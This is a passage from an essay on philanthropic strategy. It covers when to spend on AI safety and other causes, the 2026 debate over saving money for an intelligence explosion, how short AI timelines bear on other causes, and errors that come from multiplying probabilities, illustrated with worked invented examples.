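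*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) models a single philanthropist who wants to maximise the probability that humanity builds safe AI. The philanthropist spends money on safety research and on influence over AI development, both of which accumulate over time and have diminishing returns. Influence can also become harder to win as competition for it grows. The model's user enters forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how fast the philanthropist's capital will grow.

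The model can include a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI. When it sounds, the philanthropist learns the arrival date and wants to spend all remaining money before then. A reliable alarm makes it safer to hold money back. But research and influence take time to build, so a philanthropist who saves everything for the alarm will have too little of either.

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk report, spending just over 1% a year might do up to 40% worse than the best schedule.

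Trammell argued in a comment that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. For example, the value of spending after the fire alarm rather than before it seemed to depend on the units of money. A plan to spend $10 million should be equally good whether the model counts it as 10 million dollars or as 10 units of a million dollars.

Trammell also questioned treating all funders as a single actor. He instead models a game in which each funder responds to what the others spend, which partly explains why he reached different conclusions. If others will fund a project anyway, a patient funder may do better to save. But he allowed that the single-actor model might be accurate enough for AI safety, where a few funders supplied much of the money.

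Dickens, who wrote the essay on long-term existential risk, also built a model of when to spend on reducing it. In that model, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, which is the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range. The simple formula shows how models can produce such different rates even if they assign the work the same value. When doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar, the right rate is 5% for someone who thinks the opportunity has a one in twenty chance of ending each year, and 35% for someone who thinks the chance is about one in three.

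Cook and Corlouer's percentages are now mostly out of date because they describe funders in 2022, before the recent growth in AI companies and in their shareholders' wealth. The structure of their model is less dated, particularly its assumption that the philanthropist wants to have spent everything by the time AGI arrives. MacAskill rejects that assumption.

### The 2026 dispute over large donors

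MacAskill now argues that large donors should give most of their money during an intelligence explosion rather than before it, and that they shouldn't treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly as a result. He makes this argument in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson.

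Part of his argument is that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect AI investments to multiply by perhaps 10 to 100 times, and markets don't seem to have priced this in. At an ordinary return of 5% a year, waiting three years would increase her money by only 16%, so a short wait is hard to justify without either exceptional returns or much better ways to spend the money later.

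Charities now struggle to grow because they can't hire enough good people. MacAskill thinks that if AI systems can do the work instead, a donor could buy large amounts of research on biodefence, information security, how AI systems work internally, or neglected questions in philosophy. He and Davidson also expect prices to shift so quickly that donors who adapt before large institutions do will find "crazy philanthropic bargains". Forethought's follow-up, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), discusses how donors could spend money on AI labour and why the wealthiest should consider handing much of their giving to others.

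The proposal became the subject of a public dispute in August. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reported that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The critics, who had seen the draft, thought the figure should be 30–50%. With a budget of $1 billion, the donor would give $50 million over about three and a half years under the draft's suggestion, and $300–500 million under the critics'.

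The critics' main objection to waiting is that other donors' money will grow even faster. Many future donors already own AI shares, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who have promised to give but haven't been able to sell. In the critics' example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year would supply half of all philanthropic funding. If she waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, the others would be giving a trillion dollars a year, and her share would be about 1%.

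The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of the total. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if philanthropy as a whole achieved at least 50 times as much in the later year as it does now. MacAskill could reply that cheap AI labour might cause such an increase. But the critics' point shows that any calculation based only on investment returns is incomplete, since a tenfold gain doesn't help if everyone else funding the same work also gains tenfold and many new donors join them.

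Estimates of how much new money will come are very uncertain. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion at current valuations. Spending 10% of that each year would be $40 billion. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

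Suppose the $400 billion also grows tenfold, and its owners spend 10% a year. They would then give $400 billion a year, and the critics' donor with $10 billion would supply about 2.4% of the total. If only a tenth of the new money went to the problems she cares about, she would supply 20% of their funding. She could supply 50% today, so her share would fall by a factor of about 20 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. A large donor therefore needs to forecast giving in her own field as well as in philanthropy generally.

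The new money might also fail to appear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and notes that several major safety funders probably have much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled.

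A crash would hurt a donor who had followed the advice to invest in AI shares and give later. But if influence depends on a donor's share of total funding, as the critics argue, a donor who had kept money elsewhere would have unusual influence after the crash, because other funders would have lost most of their money. This is a reason to hold some money back without putting all of it into AI companies.

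A reader commenting on the Manifund version of the critique also doubted that anyone can count on exceptional returns, arguing that if they were so easy to get, everyone in MacAskill's position should start a trading firm. The critics replied that they expected large gains too, and that their disagreement was about how much philanthropy would grow.

### Whether money can replace time

The critics also object that some work takes years, however much money is spent on it. New organisations have to find out what they are good at, build trust among their staff and earn a reputation. Donors also learn from the results of earlier grants. *We need unhobbled donors* similarly argues that new researchers need time before they can contribute, and that policymakers and AI companies are slow to trust an organisation without a track record. It concludes that existing donors lose little by giving too early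 compared with giving too late.

MacAskill accepts much of this. Carol N quotes him as saying that the best option will often be to spend now in ways that let a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He estimates that good opportunities to spend now are worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also worries that his whole argument might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on a sequence of real-world lessons that AI labour cannot speed up.

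The critics see little difference between giving that prepares for later and ordinary giving, because a grant to a new organisation is usually both. Mogensen found the same difficulty in MacAskill's earlier distinction between direct spending and investment. A donor can avoid it by describing the grant itself. For example, she can judge a plan to pay ten people to learn biosecurity grantmaking in 2027 without deciding whether it counts as preparation or ordinary giving.

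They also think MacAskill underestimates how much a donor could spend well today. Their most obvious example is politics, where they expect $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US elections. They think having wise leaders in government during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. The election figure shows that large sums can be spent quickly, but the critics don't show that another few hundred million dollars would change who wins.

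Critics object most sharply to MacAskill's suggestion that donors could eventually leave the running of their foundations to aligned AI systems. They say that waiting until AI is far more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars sounds like letting AI take over. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter on the post, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz expects that if people are dead or have lost control by then, the money can't help. If they are succeeding, he expects there will already be plenty of money.

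This leaves out a third possibility, in which humans survive and keep control but haven't decided what to do with the future. Carol N, in a reply in the comments, traces the disagreement to this case. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humans survive differ enormously in value, so he worries relatively less about extinction. A donor may see more clearly how to improve such a future once the intelligence explosion has begun. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less to gain by waiting, because safety research has to come before the systems it is meant to make safe.

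The dispute also concerns donors with far more than $10 million. Forethought describes the case for waiting as much weaker for small donors. Our donor could give her whole budget this year without exhausting the good projects in a field. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the danger that a billionaire who tried to give everything at once might attract grifters or distort the field. Our donor's intentions could also change during a long wait. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors guard against this by irrevocably giving their money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution.

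### Timelines and the period in the question

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", brought its forecasts forward in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" on 10 November 2026, three months after the critics published. All of the update's writers now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the writer who expected it soonest gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

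The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. This is more direct than an argument about what AI might do one day, but it is still an estimate, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts can change quickly. In August the group had reported that its timelines were only slightly shorter than before. A donor who completely rewrote her plan after each update would have done so twice in a year.

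The November forecast changes what the two sides' percentages mean. In August, "before the end of 2029" could stand for "before the intelligence explosion". If the explosion begins in 2027, the years before the end of 2029 include the period in which MacAskill wants large donors to spend most of their money. Under his principle, they should then give much more than 5% by the end of 2029, and he and his critics could agree on the amount but still disagree about whether to spend it before or after AI takes over research.

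Whether shorter AGI timelines favour spending now depends on what money can do after AGI. If AGI ends a donor's chance to do good, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, a higher chance of early AGI works like a higher discount rate, and she should spend faster. If money becomes more useful once AGI arrives, early AGI brings the best time to spend closer and shortens the time the fund has to survive.

Aird's question about direct work "this century" does not separate spending now from saving in a fund for 2050. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century's worth of technological progress into a decade or less. If so, the question would also fail to separate the years before that decade, the decade itself and everything that follows.

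A calendar decade has a similar problem if nobody knows when the decisive years will be. A donor can instead plan around events, dividing time into the periods before AI can replace the best human researchers, while AI is transforming research and the economy, and after the pace of change has slowed. She can then keep the same plan if the forecast dates move again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which challenges people can leave to superintelligent AI that shares human aims. They make exceptions for challenges that arise before such help is available and for opportunities that close early. A donor can apply the same test to her grants. It may make sense to leave a philosophical question about future populations, since AI systems might make years of progress on it in weeks. Food production after a nuclear war is a poor challenge to leave because, as a commenter on the critics' post points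 out, someone has to grow the plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and build the pilot factories, and the risk of war may rise sharply as AGI approaches.

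## Combining the answers when they depend on each other

A donor can have a good argument for each of her answers to the four questions and still end up with a plan that makes no sense, because the arguments may assume different futures. Suppose she chooses existential risk because she believes in the time of perils and expects very little risk after this century. She then decides to invest her $10 million until 2150, because people will know more by then. If she is right about the risk, her fund will pay out after the danger has passed. If she is wrong, she loses much of her reason for preferring existential risk to malaria nets.

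Answers are hard to combine when the questions share a premise, meaning a claim that affects more than one answer. Such questions often fail the separability test; for example, the best target may depend on when the donor spends. Even when they pass, she can't treat the answers as independent, because one mistake about the future can make several of them wrong.

### Four shared premises

| Premise | Existential risk or another target? | Which catastrophe? | Particular risks or risk factors? | Now or later? |
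|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later risk falls quickly | Surviving this century is worth far more | Extinction outweighs a temporary dictatorship by more | Institutions that would reduce risk in later centuries matter less | Spend before the danger passes |
| Transformative AI arrives soon | Slow health and animal projects may lose much of their value | AI takeover and seizures of power become more urgent | Slow reforms may come too late | A long wait looks worse, unless money does more good once AI has arrived |
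| Lock-in is near | Improving the futures that avoid catastrophe gains value | A dictatorship may last as long as humanity | Work on values and institutions gains value if it can finish in time | Spend before the lock-in |
| Only people alive now count | Existential risk work has to compete on present lives saved | Extinction matters for the deaths it causes, not the lives it prevents | Broad work that also helps people today gains value | Waiting for centuries helps nobody who counts |

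The moral premise in the last row is one of several the donor might hold, and a donor who prioritises preventing suffering would fill in the row differently.

The premises also affect one another. AI could bring a lock-in, and it could end the time of perils by helping people control other dangers. A donor who changes her mind about when AI will arrive may therefore have to revise two other rows.

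### An invented example with two scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented. In scenario A, most of the existential risk falls in the next ten years, and money that arrives later cannot reduce it. In scenario B, the danger comes later, and researchers will understand it better by then. The donor gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. Health work does the same amount of good in both scenarios, whenever she pays for it.

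| Option | Score in A | Score in B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk work now | 100 | 4 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 4 = 42.4 |
| Existential risk work later | 0 | 8 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 |
| Health work | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose she answers the questions separately, before working out the last column. She first asks whether existential risk is the best target. It is in A, by 100 to 10, but not in B, where even the better of the two risk options scores only 8. The answer is no with a probability of 0.6. She then asks whether existential risk work is better done now. It is in A, but in B waiting is better by 8 to 4, so the answer is again no with a probability of 0.6.

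Because she answers "probably no" to both questions, she funds health work and gets 10, although the option she rejected has an expected value of 42.4.

She made this mistake because she asked which answer was more likely but not how much was at stake. In B, she would lose 6 by choosing existential risk work now over health, whereas in A she would lose 90 by choosing health over existential risk work now. A 40% chance of losing 90 is much more serious than a 60% chance of losing 6.

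She could also wrongly treat the answers as independent and multiply their probabilities. She would then calculate the chance that existential risk is the best target and that the work is better done now as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The real chance is 0.4, because both claims are true in A and both are false in B.

### Scoring whole options

The donor can avoid these mistakes by comparing complete plans:

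1. List a few scenarios that differ on the shared premises.
2. List whole options, each with a target, a kind of work and a date.
3. Score every option in every scenario.
4. Multiply each score by the probability of its scenario and add up the results.
5. Change the shared premises one at a time and see which change alters the choice.

Her scenarios should describe things that her grant can't change, such as when AI arrives. If she made "an AI catastrophe happens" a scenario, she would hide the value of safety research, which comes largely from making that scenario less likely. It is simpler to include any change in the probability of catastrophe in the option's score.

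The last step matters because nobody has reliable figures for the others. In the invented example, health work becomes the best option only after one of these changes:

| What she changes | Original figure | Health work becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of scenario A | 40% | Below 6.25% |
| Score of existential risk work now in A | 100 | Below 19 |
| Score of existential risk work now in B | 4 | Below −50 |
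| Score of health work | 10 | Above 42.4 |

She can stop worrying about how much existential risk work would achieve in B, because its expected value would still be 40 even if it achieved nothing there. She should spend her time on the probability of A, the score of 100, and whether she has undervalued the alternative. A donor who replaced health work with a campaign for farmed animals, and who gave animals substantial moral weight, might find that the campaign scored more than 42.4.

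Several smaller errors can together put existential risk work below health work, even if none of them would alone. Changing only the probability of A to 15%, or only the score there to 40, is not enough to do this. With both changes, existential risk work now is worth 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 4 = 9.4, slightly less than health work.

The same table gives an upper limit on the value of further research. If the donor could learn which scenario was true before spending, she would choose existential risk work now in A and health work in B, for an expected value of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. That is only 3.6 more than she gets by acting on her present beliefs. Waiting ten years for a study would lose far more expected value than the study could add, because in A the danger would be over by then.

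Real models can be very sensitive to one shared premise. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model pointed out that, under the time of perils hypothesis, most of the value may lie more than 500 years away. The recommendation a user gets could then depend on whether she gives that period no weight or very little. If she enters zero because the far future feels remote, she may not realise that this also settles the choice of target.

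### Three dates for the arrival of AI

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) applies part of this method to a real decision. It compares how much a person could achieve, which it calls leverage, in scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This comparison leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows if there is no takeover. Early arrival seems to favour action, because the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the people who stay in control then waste the future. Two researchers therefore estimated the chance that a world without a takeover would also avoid four other failures. These are one researcher's figures:

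| Chance of success | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything is avoided | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Each percentage assumes success in the rows above it. Forethought gives 14% for the last cell, but the four figures multiply to about 16%. The other researcher was much less hopeful about people's values and got totals of 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. Both ranked 2035 highest. They thought a sudden arrival in 2027 would make a seizure of power easier, while a late arrival would give China's government more influence.

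On these figures, someone working against takeover has more leverage in 2027 than in 2035 only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more in 2027, or 54% more on the other researcher's estimates. Forethought thinks researchers who can start immediately may meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. For work on improving futures without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours planning for 2045, when takeover is less likely to make the work pointless.

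The ranking of the dates is fragile. Both researchers had expected the latest date to look best, and they say 2027 could have come first if they had made the estimates on another day.

A donor still has to weight each year by its probability. Suppose she gives 2027 a 50% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, and could reduce takeover risk equally in both. Using the figures in the table, 2027 contributes 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 to the value of her work and 2035 contributes 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.081. She should plan mainly for 2027, although she has less leverage there.

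### When to divide the money

In the two-scenario example, the donor's uncertainty about whether A or B is true is no reason to split her money. If returns are constant, she loses 42.4 units of value for every 10 she gains by moving money from existential risk work to health. Splitting the money makes her result more predictable but worse on average.

The answer changes when returns diminish. Suppose again that the good done rises with the square root of spending. If the whole budget would score 42.4 on the leading option and 10 on health, she should give about 5% to health, which does less than 3% more good than funding the leading option alone. If the scores were 12 and 10, she should give 41% to health and would do about 30% more good. Splitting the budget therefore helps most when the leading options have similar scores and the donor is large enough to use up the best opportunities in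 each.

Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives an example from a very large funder, which works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes, each have a bar, the least good per dollar they will accept from a grant. Moving money to the organisation with the higher bar does more good with the same money, so Coefficient Giving tries to keep the two bars level. Its own bar in global health is now roughly one year of healthy life per $100.

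Rethink Priorities' model uses a similar procedure. It assigns an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and after each step it lowers the score of any fund that received money. The organisation's *Cross-Cause Fund*, which follows the model's recommendations, distributed just over $700,000 in its first round. That is less than one step, so diminishing returns alone would give a fund this small little reason to divide its money.

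Moral uncertainty gives a different reason to divide the budget. Rethink Priorities argue that putting everything into one cause takes extremely high confidence in judgements about morality and risk. That claim is too strong for a donor who can place all her moral views on one scale, since she can average over them as she averages over scenarios. But another donor may have no common scale for a year of a hen's suffering and a life in the far future. She might then give each view some influence over the budget, so that the view with the largest numbers doesn't decide everything. Rethink Priorities combine up to nine ways of doing this, including a form of bargaining between moral views.

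One leader at Coefficient Giving sees GiveWell's well-tested programmes as a modestly valuable way to diversify across worldviews, alongside the funder's riskier policy and research grants. Another disagrees, and thinks the comparison of bars already accounts for the value of diversifying.

### Whether short AI timelines make other causes useless

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* complains that people often frame priorities as "AI Safety vs. everything else". The argument for choosing AI safety on these terms runs as follows:

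1. Transformative AI will arrive soon, and other causes will have little effect on the future except through it.
2. The only effective work is therefore work that makes its arrival go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, does that.
4. Only direct work on AI is therefore effective.

The argument for prioritising existential risk combines a forecast, a claim about how long the effects of other work last, and a choice of project. A donor can accept the forecast and reject the other two.

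People defend the opening step in three ways. The optimistic defence is that an AI with good aims will soon cure malaria and end factory farming, so working on them now is pointless. But solving most problems takes more than research. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, a call for proposals on global health, describes a future in which AI does decades of biology research in a few years. Regulatory approval and distribution would then delay treatments for the world's poorest people. AI might also speed up drug design while leaving clinical trials and manufacturing almost as slow as before. Trial centres in poorer countries take years to build, so they could be more valuable if AI arrives early.

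The prospects also depend on who opposes a solution. No industry will use AI to obstruct the fight against malaria, but meat companies can use it to make factory farming cheaper. Many people want cheap meat, and an AI that faithfully served people's present wishes would help them get it. In March 2026, during *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, EA Forum users discussed whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. In the thread *AGI & Animals*, one participant read the final vote as leaning slightly towards no, with a great deal of uncertainty.

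Even if AI solves a problem in five years, the donor can do good in the meantime. The optimistic defence would also count against work on AI safety, because an AI able to solve every other problem might solve the remaining safety problems too.

According to the pessimistic defence, nothing else will matter because AI will kill everyone. How much this reduces the value of other causes depends on the probability. At Ord's estimate of one in ten, they keep about 90% of their value. Rethink Priorities' model applies the same AI discount to every fund outside AI risk, however soon the benefits arrive. But a catastrophe in ten years would destroy much more of the value of a campaign to change the law, which may take twenty years, than of a malaria net, which does most of its good within about three. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities accepted in the comments on the model that the AI discount is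 shaky.

A very high probability of catastrophe can favour charities that help people soon as well as AI work. According to *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI above 99% has three options: alignment research, a global moratorium, or accepting death and funding those charities. The charities look good because there would be almost no long future to protect.

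The third defence is that AI will change the world so much that current plans will be useless, so donors should save their money until things settle. This is a reason to delay spending, but it gives no reason to change targets. It also applies to AI policy, since today's laws and companies may not survive the change either. A cause also loses its experts when work on it stops, and some knowledge, such as what makes chickens suffer, should stay useful. Predictions of total upheaval have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell expected that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, nuclear weapons would have led to human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government.

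The claim that only direct work on AI helps is the weakest step. Disease surveillance would matter if someone used AI to design a pathogen, and evidence about animal minds could influence how AI systems treat animals. Some direct work may do harm, if concern about safety leads people to found companies that speed up AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) proposes a "third way" for effective altruism, which is to help the transition to a world with AGI go well. This means expanding beyond traditional AI safety to neglected subjects such as AI welfare and the character of AI systems. MacAskill argues against the two alternatives of treating effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade away and refocusing it on older causes such as global health.

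These objections show that other causes still have value if timelines are short, but not that they are as good as AI work. AI work could do more good even if every other project kept its full value. The next example, also invented, separates the two claims. Its last two columns give expected values for a donor who thinks AI has a 50% or an 80% chance of arriving soon.

| Option | AI soon | AI later | 50% chance of soon | 80% chance of soon |
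|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Twenty-year clinic programme | 3 | 20 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| AI safety research | 30 | 12 | 21 | 26.4 |

The higher probability nearly halves the value of the clinics and barely affects the nets. Once the chance of early AI passes 62.5%, the nets are worth more than the clinics. AI safety research scores highest in both columns, and would do so even if the clinics lost nothing. But if the donor expects high existential risk in every later century, she might divide the scores for safety research by ten, to 2.1 or 2.6. She would then choose the clinics at 50% and the nets at 80%. In this example, the timing of AI affects which health project is best but not whether she should fund health at all, which depends on later risk.

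### The 2026 debate among funders outside AI

In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects other donors to give much more in the coming years. It wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow in time to use that money. AI progress was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes well, the world may become so rich that it needs much less health philanthropy, so a funder with a fixed health budget should spend it sooner. Coefficient Giving was also rapidly expanding its AI work, so it treated short timelines as a reason to speed up its health giving rather than abandon the cause.

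In August, Conrad (2026) argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that most grantmakers outside AI had prepared for new money from AI and for little else. Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, was about 70% confident in some version of the claim. Conrad compared this with the 2024 US election. By Conrad's account, most health and climate funders didn't plan for Donald Trump winning, though the chance was roughly even, and they were unprepared for the cuts to foreign aid and climate spending that followed.

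Conrad suggests choosing more projects that would still be useful if AI came soon, and looking for new ones that would be far more useful in that case. For example, if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, laws that ban its sale may become the main obstacle, so work on regulation would become more valuable relative to laboratory research. A commenter thought the best part of the argument was that funders could look for projects that do well on both short and long timelines without predicting when AI will come.

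Animal advocates have drawn opposite conclusions from the same forecast. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists several reasonable responses. Advocates who can't predict or influence what happens after AI arrives should pursue quick results, such as helping shrimp farmers to adopt less painful slaughter. Those who think they can influence it should prepare, perhaps by preventing bans on cultivated meat or by encouraging AI systems to care about animals. The writer is least optimistic about the pursuit of quick results, because it may make it less likely that factory farming has almost ended by the time AI arrives. The choice therefore depends less on when AI arrives than on whether present work can still have an effect afterwards.

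*Input needed* argues that slow campaigns are no longer viable. Campaigners for cage-free eggs once won company pledges with deadlines almost a decade away, then used them to press for state laws. The post argues that nobody can plan that far ahead now, because transformative AI may arrive at any time before 2040. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, had tentatively concluded that the field didn't yet need radical changes, and that some promising ideas needed more research before anyone funded them. Their review took about two days, and forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI have since moved earlier. The 2026 *Request for proposals for AI x animals* took a middle course, asking for work that could be valuable across a range of scenarios.

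A commenter, Dicentra, asked Conrad why someone who had come to expect AI so soon would stay in another field. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, but replied that they know their own fields well and might be worse at choosing AI grants than someone hired from an AI organisation. Conrad also admitted that staying might be a form of denial. Expertise is a reason for a specialist to keep her job, but it is a much weaker reason for a donor with $10 million and no specialism to keep funding the same field, because she can move her money without learning to make the grants herself.

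## Mistakes that splitting can introduce

If a donor splits her question into enough claims, any plan can look implausible. AppliedDivinityStudies raised this objection in a comment on the post where Aird, writing as MichaelA, listed his cruxes. The commenter guessed that an introduction to effective altruism rests on about twenty claims, and that a reader might reasonably give each a probability between 50% and 90%. At 70% each, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.08%. But the commenter's own confidence in the basic framework was closer to 50%, more than 600 times as high.

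The 0.08% figure is right only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning some are true wouldn't change her credence in the others. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* gives the limits for two claims that may be connected. The probability that both are true is at most the lower of the two credences and at least their sum minus 1. For two claims at 60% each, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. By the same reasoning, the probability that twenty claims at 70% each are all true can be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

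### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

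Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages went well:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages as they looked in 2015, without imagining how strong a candidate Trump would seem after four successes. In an invented example, a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the first stage, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. The correct chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or about 27%. Once the candidate has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

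People also leave out other routes to the same result. *Arbital's Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference site, notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention. Aird's chain has the same weakness, because a donor can fund pandemic prevention without accepting longtermism.

The remaining cause is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. The markets' 74% implied roughly a 90% chance at one of the last two stages and 80% at the other. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. But someone who never gives any single step more than 80% can't give a ten-step plan more than an 11% chance, however good the plan is.

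Arbital concedes that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The stronger evidence against Silver's method is the 25% chance it implied for Trump after four stages.

Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should reason this way. He had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that people can use the name to dismiss an argument because it has several stages, without finding a mistake in it.

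Another commenter showed why Kaufman's precautions might not be enough. By Kaufman's figures, a frozen body had only about a 3% chance of staying properly preserved. If one did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make most of the later steps more likely. With about thirty probabilities to adjust, Kaufman could easily have missed some of these connections.

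A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters broke questions down all the time. In July 2025 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, described decomposition as part of the "toolbox" of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in such tournaments. Neither is a controlled test, but both count against giving up the method.

### What a small product means for a decision

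AppliedDivinityStudies didn't conclude that people should abandon effective altruism. One reason was that an unlikely claim can matter a great deal if it is true. Another was that the alternatives might be even less likely to be right. The commenter quoted the economist Tyler Cowen's advice to choose the view you think is right "at 1.05 percent certainty" over one at 1.03 percent.

Aird accepted both reasons but thought the commenter had confused how likely a claim is to be true with how likely it is that, all things considered, one should act roughly as if it were true. He thought 50% was much too high a credence that the basic framework of effective altruism is correct, given how uncertain people should be about ethics and decision theory, but he still expected to act on the framework for the rest of his life.

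In an invented example, there is a 4% probability that all of a plan's claims are true. If they are, the plan does 500 units of good, and otherwise it does none, so its expected value is 20 units. If the alternative is certain to do 10 units, a donor who trusts these figures and maximises expected value should choose the plan, even though she is 96% sure that at least one of its claims is false. But if the probability were 0.08%, the plan would have to do 12,500 units of good just to match the alternative, and she would need evidence that it could do that much.

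A commenter called Paal_SK disagreed with Aird about the most basic claims, which a whole worldview depends on. Paal_SK thought people should act as though the most likely theory about these claims were true. Aird replied that nobody should accept a 49% chance of ten years of torture in exchange for a certain dollar, even though the torture probably won't happen. Paal_SK agreed about ordinary decisions but still made an exception for basic claims, because believing one of them changes how a person judges the evidence for it. Even if Paal_SK is right, the exception hardly affects a donor's choice between this decade and 2050, since she can choose either without committing to a worldview.

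MichaelStJules's claim that Aird was more than half downside-focused also came from multiplying probabilities. Aird gave 75% for rejecting suffering-focused views and 65% for rejecting downside-focused views. The product is 48.75%, and MichaelStJules counted the remaining 51.25% as downside-focused.

The 51.25% has two parts:

- 25%: suffering-focused ethics is right.
- 75% × 35% = 26.25%: suffering-focused ethics is wrong, but a downside-focused view is right anyway.

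Aird replied that the first part need not be downside-focused. The total would pass 50% only if at least 95% of that 25% were downside-focused. Aird agreed that he was probably close to 50%, and possibly above it, but said that the spreadsheet alone didn't show this. A donor who subtracts a product from 100% should check what the remainder contains before naming it.

Aird left his multiplied total out of the post because he doubted it. He had considered not publishing the post, mainly because multiplying a single chain of claims might make people lose too much confidence in their conclusions. He also had little faith that his credences reflected even his own views. He still thought that multiplying them could be "somewhat fruitful and interesting".

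### Experiments on dividing a question

Splitting can also make something look too likely. It tends to lower an estimate when the parts are steps that must all happen, and to raise it when they are alternatives of which one is enough.

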